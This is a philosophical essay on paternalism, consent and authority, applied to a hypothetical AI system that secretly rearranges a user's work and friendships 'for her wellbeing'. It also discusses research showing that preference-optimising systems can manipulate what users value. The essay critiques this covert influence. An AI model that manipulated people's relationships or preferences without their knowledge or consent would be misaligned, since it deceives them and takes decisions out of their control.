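Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because of the attitude it involves. In a 2000 paper, Seana Shiffrin argued that a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter properly under that person's control, because she thinks hers is better. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defined paternalism as trying to improve someone's life because of a low opinion of that person's ability to make the right decision, even given the relevant information. He thought this fails to treat the person as the equal of other citizens, who are presumed able to form and pursue their own idea of a good life.

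The condition about information matters in Ana's case. If the company thought only that she hadn't noticed her manager's effect, it would tell her. If it acts in secret because it expects her to decide badly even when told, it doubts her judgement as well as her knowledge. On this view, the company wrongs her even if she never finds out and the plan works perfectly.

The obvious reply is that the designers' low opinion of Ana's judgment may be accurate, if the system really does choose better than she does. This reply is a bigger problem for Quong's account than for Shiffrin's, because Shiffrin can say the disrespect lies in taking over the decision. If a much better writer rewrote Ana's letters to her sister before they went out, she could object to the rewriting even if she had no complaint about his belief that he writes better.

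Kantians put respect for a person's agency at the centre of ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that paternalism treats people as mere means to their own good. Kantian theories prohibit lying and force even to protect others, so they also rule out the paternalist's usual methods.

*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) applies this to AI assistants, in response to Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI system should remain uncertain about people's objectives while learning them from what people do. Wright gives the example of a patient who knows that a painful treatment would be good for her overall but refuses it out of fear. She worries that a system designed to satisfy preferences would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then pressure or manipulate her into it. A Kantian system would assume that the patient wants to be happy and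 needs the treatment to be happy, but not that she has chosen it. It would first respect her refusal, and then help her with her fear.

Soft paternalism gives no reason to override this patient, who knows all the facts, as long as her fear leaves the choice voluntary. If the system's first priority is getting her treated, calming her is only a means to that end, and a frightening story about untreated patients might work just as well. A system that put her refusal first could still offer to put her in touch with someone who has had the treatment, but it would have to accept her answer if she declined. One weakness of Wright's account is that it doesn't say how much help, such as daily reminders, a system may offer before the help becomes pressure.

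Wright also seems too quick to assume that a preference-based system must get this wrong. Russell's system could learn that the patient strongly prefers to make her own medical decisions. Wright answers that such a system would then at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine, since it would still value her choice only as a means to her good.

### The case for interfering

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), defends coercing people for their own good. She is a hard paternalist about means: she would force people to act in ways that serve their ends, but would not choose those ends for them. She thinks psychologists have shown that people often fail to take effective means to their own ends, and that it is not kind to let them fail. She would ban cigarettes, for instance. In her view, such a law must prevent something that works against people's own long-term ends, be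 effective, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way of preventing the harm.

She answers the charge of insult by arguing that everyone, including legislators, is prone to these errors, so a law that allows for them doesn't rank anyone below anyone else. On her view, respecting people doesn't require pretending that they reason better than they do. This is a good reply for a public law that binds the people who make it, but it is less convincing for Ana's system, which judges Ana in particular and doesn't tell her.

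A ban on cigarettes also stops smokers who have thought about it and prefer the pleasure to the extra years. A personalised system could reduce this problem by restricting only people whose smoking defeats their own goals. But it would have to know a great deal about everyone's goals, and two neighbours could face different rules because of a prediction neither can check.

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) wants the benefits of personalisation without the coercion. He describes evidence that graphic warning labels on sugary drinks have less influence on people who struggle with self-control than on people who don't. People in one large sample would also have paid about a dollar, on average, not to see the labels. A uniform measure can therefore succeed on average while failing to help the people it was meant for and annoying the rest.

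Sunstein's alternative is the "choice engine". People tell it something about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. It could help with present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. He cites a study of car buyers who treated a dollar of later fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. A choice engine could ask about a buyer's driving and rank cars as good, better and best for her, taking running costs into account.

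Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. In Sunstein's example of retirement savings, an engine that just presents suitable plans may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic engine would make some plans, such as those with high fees, harder to choose by adding warnings or extra clicks. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best. Sunstein favours broad freedom of choice because people care about different things. He also warns that a company might use a choice engine to enrol workers in plans that suit the company, and he calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

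In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) claims that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome their biases. McCord objects in the Cosmos Institute essay that this confuses autonomy with having options. A person could keep every option and still rely on the engine to determine what counts as a good choice. If she loves fast cars, the engine has to classify that as a preference or a bias, and after years of following its advice she may accept its classification. She could still opt out, but she might have lost the independent judgement to know when she should.

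The objection is most plausible where choices shape a person's values, as choices of friends and careers do. It seems exaggerated for cars, since people have long bought the car a knowledgeable friend recommended and remained capable of running their lives. A choice engine could also show Ana its classification and let her change it, which would answer much of the objection.

Sunstein offers little support for Ana's system in any case. She has never told it what she wants or seen a recommendation, and she can't opt out of something she doesn't know about. Conly's argument doesn't fit the system well either, because her examples are laws that people can read and vote to repeal.

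### Conditions for an AI system to benefit someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to state precisely when an AI system benefits a person and when it wrongs her. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. Their model uses three sets:

- *Q* contains all the ways of living open to a person, given her resources, her abilities and her society.
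- *Q\** contains those that also keep her above a minimum on each of a list of basic capabilities, such as health, bodily integrity and relationships with others.
- *M* contains the ways of living in *Q* that no other available one beats by her own considered values. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every one of her goals and better for at least one.

London and Heidari then give two conditions for an interaction to be permissible. First, it must not empty *Q\**, so she must still have some way of living above all the minimums. Second, for every life that was in *M*, some life available afterwards must be at least as good for each of her goals.

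Suppose Ana has two goals, a successful career and close friendships, and three jobs open to her. Research scores 8 for career and 4 for friendship, teaching scores 5 and 7, and her present job scores 4 and 3. Research and teaching are both in *M*, since each is better than the other for one goal. Her present job isn't, because both of the others score higher on each goal. The system could close off her present job without breaking the second condition. But it could not replace teaching with a job that scored 9 and 6, even though that job has a higher total (15 against 12), because no remaining option would give her as much friendship as teaching did.

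The second condition therefore works as a limit, since a gain for one of her goals can't make up for a loss to another. It also avoids the single score that caused problems when options were on a par.

A system can meet both conditions without being beneficial. London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful only if it improves a person's basic capabilities or helps her pursue the life she values. An AI system that finds earthquake victims does the first, and one that helps a small business owner build a website may do the second. A speaker that plays music on command gives most people a new option but does neither.

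They allow paternalism in rare cases. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them absent-mindedly boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. The other drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because it passes four tests:

- The friend knows what the passenger would choose, by his own values, if he were thinking clearly.
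- The passenger is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The interference costs him less than the mistake would.

Software can pass similar tests, especially if people install it themselves. One example is a program that a person sets up while sober to stop herself from sending messages while drunk.

Ana's system might pass most of these tests, but it clearly fails the one about time, because it had a whole year to tell her. Its paternalism was therefore unjustified, however well her year went. The same test distinguishes the system from Mill's passer-by at the bridge, who had only seconds to give a warning.

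London and Heidari distinguish unjustified paternalism from several other wrongs that AI systems can commit or assist:

- *Coercion* is getting someone to choose what you want by force or by threatening to make her worse off. A recruitment site that people can't do without might demand private data in return for access to jobs.
- *Deception* is steering someone away from what she would prefer by controlling her information. A chatbot might encourage users to believe that it has feelings, so that they confide in it.
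- *Exploitation* is getting someone to act for your material advantage, or a third party's, without regard to her own goals. Some social media platforms profit from attention even when the time spent there is bad for their users.

They treat all of these as forms of domination, a wrong that concerns the power one party has over another.

Whether Ana's system deceives her in their sense depends on whether she got the year she would have preferred. If she did, the secrecy counts as unjustified paternalism under the model. That seems right, though many people would also call it deception.

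A more serious gap is that London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed, leaving changes in them to later work. Suppose the system spent months getting Ana to care less about friendship, and only then replaced the teaching job with the one that scored 9 and 6. By her new values, the replacement might well be better in every way that matters to her, so the second condition would no longer protect her. To close the gap, the designers would need to ask something like Christman's question about how she came to have her current values.

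## Consent and endorsement

If Ana's AI system can change what she values, acting in line with her values isn't enough to protect her. Many people would say the system also needs her permission. The fullest account of when permission counts comes from medicine, where doctors routinely do things to people that would be assault without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), during the twentieth century medicine gave up the assumption that "doctor knows best" and tried to put patients in charge of their own care. Rules for research developed in reaction to abuses such as the Nazi experiments.

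### What makes consent valid

Lawyers and doctors usually list five elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept this as a list of what institutions look for but reject it as a definition. A doctor undergoing a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without anyone telling her about it, so informed consent requires understanding but not disclosure.

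On their definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. Someone who authorises an act uses her own right to decide to give another person the right to act, and she takes on some responsibility for what follows. Going along with a plan isn't enough. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't authorised it, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

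Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorisation from effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. If a well-informed nineteen-year-old gives a kidney to her twin sister in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are twenty-one, she has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't legally effective. The opposite can happen under a North Carolina statute, which treats a signed form as valid consent even if nobody told the patient anything, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

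Suppose Ana once ticked a box under forty pages of terms, one of which mentioned "wellbeing-oriented personalisation". The company may then have effective consent, but she hasn't authorised anyone to let a friendship fade. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and wrongly accepts fewer signatures from people who didn't understand or weren't free. A tick box does badly on the last count. The company would do better to have Ana explain in her own words what the system may do with her messages. (Faden and Beauchamp restricted their analysis to medicine and research, so applying it to software goes further than they did.)

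Each condition is harder to meet when a system keeps adapting. Competence is the ability to perform a particular task at a particular time. Someone in an acute manic episode may be unable to decide about treatment but able to do so a month later. Ana is competent to let the system move a meeting, but at two in the morning after a quarrel she may not be competent to decide whether to drop a friend. A system that is always with her could learn to ask at such moments, so designers need rules about when it may raise serious matters.

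Understanding is the hardest condition of consent to meet. In January the system may only rearrange Ana's meetings. By June it may have found that changing which friends she hears from works better, which nobody at the company foresaw. Ana couldn't have understood this method in January, because it didn't exist yet. But people who join drug trials also consent to effects that nobody can predict. They can understand that the effects are uncertain, how bad they might be and how to leave the trial. Ana could understand which parts of her life the system may touch and how far it may go, and the system would need new permission for any method outside those limits.

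Whether consent is free from control depends partly on who words the request. Suppose a company tests fifty wordings, and 30 per cent of users agree to the plainest while 80 per cent agree to the most persuasive. If it adopts the most persuasive one, about half of all users will agree only because of how it asked. Designers could reduce the problem by choosing the wording people understand best and not letting the system tailor it to each user.

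Tom Beauchamp and James Childress give a longer list of elements, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*. Their list includes the professional's recommendation among the things a patient should understand. Ana would need to know that her system has a recommendation of its own and that its designers reward it when her mood improves.

### Permission that covers many acts

If the system had to ask about every change to Ana's week, she would lose much of the benefit. She could instead give standing consent, which covers later acts until she withdraws it. Faden and Beauchamp think authorisation can be broad or narrow, and that a patient can even authorise a doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment.

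Standing consent can still authorise more than a person meant to allow. Suppose Ana lets the system change one regular commitment a week. After a year it may have made fifty-two changes, each within her permission, and produced a life she would never have agreed to all at once. She therefore needs a limit on the total change since she last agreed, as well as on each step, and the permission should lapse unless she renews it.

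Tacit consent is agreement by silence. If the system writes "I'll decline Friday's dinner unless you object by noon", and Ana reads this and does nothing, she has agreed. Her silence counts as consent because she knows what it will mean and could easily object. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Ana could stop using her system more easily than the man could leave the ship, but like him she never knew what she was joining.

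Later consent has a different limit, because it can't supply permission that was missing at the time. Suppose the company shows Ana a log of the whole year and she thanks it. She can forgive what it did, give up any complaint and let it continue, but the company still didn't have her permission in March. If her thanks could change that, the company would have the same reason to try to make her grateful as a system rewarded for her approval.

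People can also bind themselves in advance. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues think it is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instructions.

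Earlier instructions have most authority when the person foresaw the state in which she would object and had good reason to distrust her judgement in it. For example, some people with bipolar disorder sign instructions while they are well and competent, asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse, since they may not be competent then.

Alice is competent both times. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have changed her mind after good news from her doctor. To help tell these apart, the assistant could let her cancel the rule at any time but wait two days before acting on the cancellation, since most cravings would have passed by then and a real change of mind would not. A rule she could not cancel would give Alice more power over her later self than most people would want anyone to have over them.

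### What someone would have agreed to

The company might say that Ana would have agreed to everything if it had explained the plan to her. People find this kind of reasoning natural in emergencies. When an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, doctors give it partly because she would have said yes.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin discussed earlier) made the classic objection in the 1970s. Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under imaginary fair conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the same thought to consent. Giving consent is using a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get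 the medal.

Enoch also discusses a second problem. There must be some reason why the unconscious patient would agree, such as her wish to go on living, and that reason already seems to justify the transfusion. If so, the fact that she would agree adds no further justification.

Enoch nevertheless thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters, and he illustrates this with two patients who would both refuse a transfusion. One is terrified of needles and regards the fear as something to overcome. The other is a Christian Scientist whose refusal comes from beliefs central to her outlook. Once the frightened patient is unconscious, the main obstacle to saving him is gone. But giving the Christian Scientist a transfusion while she is unconscious would still be what Enoch calls an assault on her self.

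This also answers the second problem. The doctor's reason for holding back is that the patient would refuse because of a deep commitment, whatever that commitment is. He needn't see any merit in her religion, and he would owe the same restraint to a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse on different grounds.

Enoch concludes that autonomy involves two separate concerns: nonalienation, which requires that a person's life fit her deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which requires that she have the final say. He thinks hypothetical consent can meet the concern about nonalienation but not the one about sovereignty. His clearest example is sex, where no claim about what someone would have said under other conditions can override her refusal.

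For Ana, a good prediction could at most show that the year fitted her commitments. It might show this for the move away from her manager, but not for the fading friendship if loyalty is central to who she is. In either case, she was conscious all year and never had the final say. Enoch mentions a similar example from Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Knowing that he would agree doesn't help justify taking it, because he would agree only to lend it on request.

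### Whether a life can be good without endorsement

Consent affects whether it is permissible to do something to Ana, while endorsement may affect whether the result is good for her. People can give either without the other. A man might freely join his family's firm but never see any point in the work. Ana never consented to the system arranging her meetings with her new friends, but she wholeheartedly endorses the friendships.

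Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, defended what philosophers now call the endorsement constraint, the view that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. Dworkin contrasted this with an additive view, on which endorsement only increases the value something already has. On the additive view, a friendship might be worth 8 points to someone who sees no value in it and 10 to someone who does. Under the constraint, it is worth 0 to the first person and 10 to the second. Kymlicka argued that a government can force people into church but can't improve their lives this way if they think prayer is a waste of time, even if they are wrong.

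If the constraint is right, some paternalism fails to benefit the person it is meant to help. But the constraint is weaker than the strict autonomy filter considered earlier, because a good can count even if the person didn't choose it. Ana endorses being able to read and her new friendships, so both meet the constraint.

Critics of the constraint include Arneson and T. M. Wilkinson (*Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, 2003). One difficulty is that some achievements seem to enrich a person's life even though she undervalues them. Kafka asked a friend to burn his manuscripts. Even if he sincerely believed that writing them had been a waste, it is hard to accept that the work added nothing to his life. A defender could say that the novels were a great achievement without being good for him, though this sounds like a conclusion drawn to save the theory.

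Pain is another difficulty for the endorsement constraint, because a woman who thinks she deserves her migraines would be better off without them, whether or not she approves of the cure. Defenders can restrict the constraint to activities and relationships, where it was already most plausible.

The constraint also permits more interference than it first appears to. If a government banned gambling, and former gamblers took up chess and came to endorse how they now spend their evenings, the ban would satisfy the constraint. Ronald Dworkin addressed the worst cases of this kind by holding that endorsement doesn't count if the method used to produce it made the person less able to think critically about the change. This rules out the implant that makes Ana glad to have it, but not the gambling ban or the arranged meetings, which left people's judgement intact.

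L. W. Sumner builds similar conditions into wellbeing itself. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) he identified wellbeing with authentic happiness, meaning a person's informed and autonomous satisfaction with her life. A missing fact matters only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. Her satisfaction is autonomous only if the standards behind it are really hers, not the result of manipulation or indoctrination.

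On Sumner's view, Ana herself determines how much the secret matters. If she read the log and did not mind, her happiness was informed enough to count towards her wellbeing. If she was horrified, it was not, and her year went less well than it seemed.

The autonomy condition covers the possibility that the system has already trained the person not to mind. But outside influences shape everyone's standards, so Sumner needs a way to tell manipulation from an ordinary upbringing. Treating authenticity as all or nothing is also a problem. If a woman is contented only because her community taught her to expect little, a strict version of the theory implies that she would lose no wellbeing if someone made her miserable. Inauthentic happiness more plausibly counts for something, but less than authentic happiness.

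### When the change produces the approval

Richard Arneson described a purer case in 2006. He imagined being married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone then offers him a pill that would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If he took it, he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime.

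The pill doesn't deceive him, and he would have no regrets. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that he should take it. Parfit's remedy is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, but this doesn't obviously help, because a stronger pill could give him new preferences of that kind too.

Rawls had already objected to this way of thinking in a 1982 essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. He argued that if we rank all lives on a shared scale of satisfaction, we treat people as "bare persons", who would abandon any conviction or loyalty for a higher place on the scale. Most people are not like this, because they love particular people, and part of loving someone is being unwilling to replace them with someone more satisfying to love.

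People leave religions, emigrate and stop drinking, and they are sometimes right to give up these old attachments. Rawls's point is compatible with this, but it suggests that a person's present attachments should count in deciding whether to keep them, and that the satisfaction of the person they might become shouldn't automatically override those attachments.

One way to defend this is to distinguish desires that will exist anyway from desires an intervention would create. A twenty-year-old who neglects his teeth is ignoring wishes he will almost certainly have at sixty. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the desires it would have given him, so none of them will be frustrated. On this view, we have reason to satisfy the desires people have or will have, but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them.

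Severe depression is a problem for the view. A severely depressed woman may want nothing and refuse treatment. She would wish to see her friends again only if the treatment worked, yet that wish seems to be a reason to treat her. A defender of the view could reply that she still has her old wishes despite the illness, which is often true, but not of every patient.

Another response is that the two sets of desires are too different for us to compare how well a life goes by each. Arneson pointed out that we would then have to be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident, though most people would be dismayed.

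In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices with this structure that don't involve a pill. Some experiences teach you what they are like in a way nothing else could, and some also change what you care about most. Having a child can do both. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it. But becoming a vampire may have changed what they think is wonderful, so you can't tell from their enthusiasm whether your present self should want it.

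This is a serious obstacle to informed consent, because the person can't know what she is agreeing to in the respect that matters most to her. Paul suggested that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she would become. Many people seem to decide to have children this way, and few would call their decision invalid.

An AI system that offered Ana a deep change could improve on this by making the change temporary. Ana and the system could agree beforehand that it would end after a month, whatever she wanted by then. The original Ana would then decide whether to continue, remembering what the change had been like. The changed Ana shouldn't make that decision, because the change might have produced her approval. The agreement is another case of binding oneself in advance, and the changed Ana might object bitterly when the month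 ended.

### Earlier, current and later preferences

Carroll and colleagues turned the problem into a mathematical model. A person has preferences θ, which the AI's actions can change, and R_θ(a) is the score that someone with those preferences would give to an action a. Over H steps, designers could total the scores in at least three ways:

- by earlier preferences: add up R_θ₀(aₜ), where θ₀ is what the person wanted at the start
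- by current preferences: add up R_θₜ(aₜ), where θₜ is what she wants at each step t
- by later preferences: add up R_θ_H(aₜ), where θ_H is what she wants at the end

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he gives 10 points to each step on which it leaves him alone and −100 to each step on which it shows him such content. A single exposure turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. These are the totals over five steps:

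| Preferences used | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 | −500 |
| Current | 50 | 300 |
| Later | 50 | 500 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it goes by his earlier preferences, but make him a conspiracy theorist if it goes by his current or later ones. With current preferences, the one bad step loses 100 points and each later step gains 100, so the total over H steps is 100H − 200, which is more than the 10H points for leaving him alone once H reaches 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can have either of two sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. If a person's long-run average score after the change can be higher than the best she could get without it, a system that goes by current preferences and plans far enough ahead will always change her.

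The model has no neutral way to settle a contest between the original Bob's scores and the believer's. If the original Bob hates what he would become so much that he gives the first exposure −1,000, the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and the original Bob could then lower his again.

Following earlier preferences protects Bob here, but if he already believed in conspiracies when he got the system, it would keep him a believer and restore his belief if he began to have doubts. Following earlier preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. If the system follows his earlier preferences, it should keep encouraging him to write poetry, however unhappy he becomes. If it follows his current preferences, it should leave him alone. If it follows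 his later ones, it should encourage him until the last step and then stop, since he would recover his old ambition and look back on the poetry with approval.

Diana is lying tired on the couch with her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people think the system should respect the wishes of the original Bob and the energetic Diana, but no rule that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently.

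Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every set of preferences the person might have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The other rules either permit influence that seems objectionable or are similarly restrictive. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

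Consent would distinguish the two cases. Diana could ask her trainer, on an energetic day, to nudge her when she is tired, whereas the original Bob would refuse. The scores don't include this information, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express what people want done to their preferences. Consent doesn't help Derek, though, because he would eagerly give it and still end up hating his life.

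### Endorsement by an ideal self

Perhaps the system should go by preferences that are better than any the person has had so far. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He started with a simple case in which you want a diamond that is in box B, but you choose box A because you wrongly think the diamond is there. In one sense you want box A, but in another you want box B, and he called the second want your "volition".

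He then extended the idea to everything people might want. He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were and had grown up further together. It should then act where these idealised wishes agree. The proposal was for humanity as a whole, and whether humanity could authorise such a system is a question about standing. But the same idea could guide a system that serves one person.

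It handles the earlier examples well. If Bob were better informed, he would presumably see through the conspiracy theories, and if Diana were more the person she wished to be, she would get off the couch. The AI also gains nothing by planting new wishes in people if the extrapolation starts from who they were before it influenced them.

Ronald Dworkin's objection still applies fully here, because nobody has agreed to anything. In Enoch's terms, idealised endorsement might show that a plan fits a person's commitments, but it can't give her the final say. Even the fit becomes doubtful as the ideal self grows less like the real person. Yudkowsky recognised this and used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. If the ideal Ana had outgrown all her friends, the real Ana could reasonably ask why that woman's wishes should govern her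 life.

There may also be more than one ideal self. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could fully appreciate all the lives open to her, because experiencing one changes how she would experience the next. If Ana would prefer a quiet life after learning about ambition first, but an ambitious life after learning about quiet first, then whoever sets the order determines which life she prefers.

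Carroll and colleagues add that we can't check the answer, because we can't put people into an ideal state of mind and ask them, and existing methods can't reliably remove the biases from what people say now. Even correct preferences could be dangerous to maximise. Derek's case shows that maximising one set of preferences can turn a person into someone who rejects them.

These objections are much weaker if the system uses the extrapolation only to decide what to tell her. In the story of the two boxes, it could tell her that the diamond is in box B and let her choose again. If her ideal wishes are too far from her current ones to explain so simply, she would have to take the system's word for them, and that is when it would most need her consent.

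## Who has the standing to act on a judgement about the good life

Suppose the designers of Ana's AI system have a correct theory of wellbeing and accurate measurements, and the system can tell which job and which friends would be best for her. The company that runs it might think that nothing more is needed, since it would only be giving her a better life. In political philosophy, the same reasoning appears as the claim that the wise should rule.

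### Why knowing best is not enough

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better which ones they are. He denies that these people therefore ought to rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy, and replies: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We defer to doctors because they know more than we do, but he thinks a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent.

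Estlund distinguishes authority, the moral power to give people duties by commanding them, from legitimacy, by which he means that it is morally permissible to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. Ana's company needs something closer to legitimacy, a permission to carry out its decisions about her life. It doesn't need authority, because it has never told her to do anything.

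In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund says that the inference from expertise to authority lacks a principle connecting the two. For Ana's company, that principle would be that others may benefit her without her agreement if the benefit is large enough. Calling the inference a fallacy therefore shows that the company's argument is incomplete, but leaves open whether it could be completed.

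Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair objection to a bare appeal to majorities. But Ana isn't appealing to a majority. She would answer "because it's my life", which Caplan's comparison doesn't address.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has a cleverer reply, which Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed, on the grounds that ignorant and irrational voters shouldn't have power over other people, not that experts deserve power. This argument works only where someone's bad judgement harms others. A careless voter helps choose everybody's government, whereas Ana's mistakes about her job mostly harm Ana herself.

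*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund hasn't blocked every form of expert rule, but gives a different reason to doubt that greater expertise brings greater authority. The available options can depend on who decides. In Ana's case, the best the system could do about her draining friend was perhaps to let the friendship fade. Only Ana could have had an honest talk with him, and even if she had handled it clumsily, the result might have been better than anything the system could achieve.

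### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz offered a principle of the kind Estlund says is missing. On his "service conception", authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. His **normal justification thesis** is, roughly, that a party has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by working things out for herself.

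Suppose Ana often works late, and each evening she has good reason either to stop at six or to carry on. On her own, she makes the right choice on 60 evenings out of 100. If she always followed the system's instructions, she would make the right choice on 85. On Raz's thesis, she should let the instruction settle the question rather than weigh it alongside her other reasons. If she overruled the system on 20 evenings and was right on only 5 of them, she would lose 15 correct choices and gain 5, reducing her total to 75.

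This is a much better argument than "I know best", because it starts from Ana's own reasons and explains what she gains by obeying. It also makes authority piecemeal, so the system might have authority over Ana about when to stop work but none over a colleague who already judges this well.

Raz added the **independence condition**, which limits the thesis to matters where getting the right result is more important than deciding for oneself. Hardly anyone needs to work out the safe dose of a drug unaided, but part of the point of choosing a friend or a religion is making the choice oneself. Raz left open exactly where the boundary lies, and much of what Ana's system does is near it. The right result plainly matters more when the system moves a meeting, and Ana's own choice plainly matters more when it comes to her old friendship, but a change of job involves both considerations.

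Even when the proviso is met, Raz's account doesn't support the system in the original story. He explains when a person ought to follow directives, and Ana never received any. He also thought people must be able to know about an authority over them, since otherwise they can't use it to guide themselves. Even if Ana ought to follow a dietitian's advice, the dietitian may not secretly swap the groceries in her kitchen.

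In *The Problem of Authority*, a later defence of the service conception, Raz acknowledges that many people found the conception implausible and that it may look too thin. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of democratic legitimacy. If a parliament passed a tax law and a consultancy that had seized the tax office issued an identical one, citizens would do equally well by following either, but most of us would think only the parliament had the standing to make it.

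*Authority and Expertise* raises a difficulty closer to Ana's case. If an expert's authority is meant to make up for someone's poor judgement, obeying the expert mustn't bring back much the same problem. Suppose Ana has a dozen wellbeing apps to choose from, each advertised as the best guide to what is good for her. If she is too poor a judge of her own good to pick a job, she may also be too poor a judge to pick an app. A public record of each app's past predictions would help her, because checking a record is easier than forecasting one's own happiness.

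### The kindly master

Philip Pettit would object to the power Ana's system has over her even if it left her alone for a month. He belongs to the republican tradition, which defines political liberty as independence from arbitrary power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an interview with Persuasion, he uses the old Roman image of a slave with a kind master. The slave can spend his days more or less as he likes, but he is still unfree because he can do so only because his master allows it.

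Ana's company is in the master's position. A new owner could buy it in the thirteenth month and change the system's objective to getting users to spend more. The system found her two good friends by using its access to her calendar and messages, and that access would be just as useful for getting her to spend. Ana could do nothing to prevent such a sale, so her good year depended on who happened to own the company.

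Pettit accepts power as long as the people subject to it control it. Ana would therefore need to be able to see what the system has done, overrule it, switch it off, and complain to somebody the company doesn't employ. Consenting once wouldn't be enough, because a person can agree to have a master.

Critics reply that this argument gives too much weight to the mere possibility of abuse. If the company has bound itself with safeguards that reduce the chance of abuse to one in a billion, Ana seems to have lost almost no freedom. This reply is strong if someone outside the company controls the safeguards. But if the company's board can repeal them at its next meeting, the low probability reflects the board's present good character, and the company is still like the kind master. Still, domination is one evil among others. A man with crippling depression might reasonably prefer a dominated life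 without depression, and Pettit's account of freedom doesn't by itself show that he is wrong.

### Power over people who disagree

Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy says that political power is proper only when it accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Because reasonable citizens disagree about the good life, the state can't base the constitution on one account of it, even a true one. Rawls applied the principle mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Quong extends it to laws in general, so he would reject even a subsidy for opera if the only argument for it was that opera makes people's lives better.

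In Estlund's version, a justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes, for example, people who think their race has a right to rule the others. But a view can be qualified without being true. Even if the pope has a direct line to God, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. If an AI system had the correct theory of wellbeing, the nun and the trader from earlier would be in the same position as the atheists. Each may reasonably doubt that the system has the right theory, and because of that doubt, being right doesn't entitle the system to rule them.

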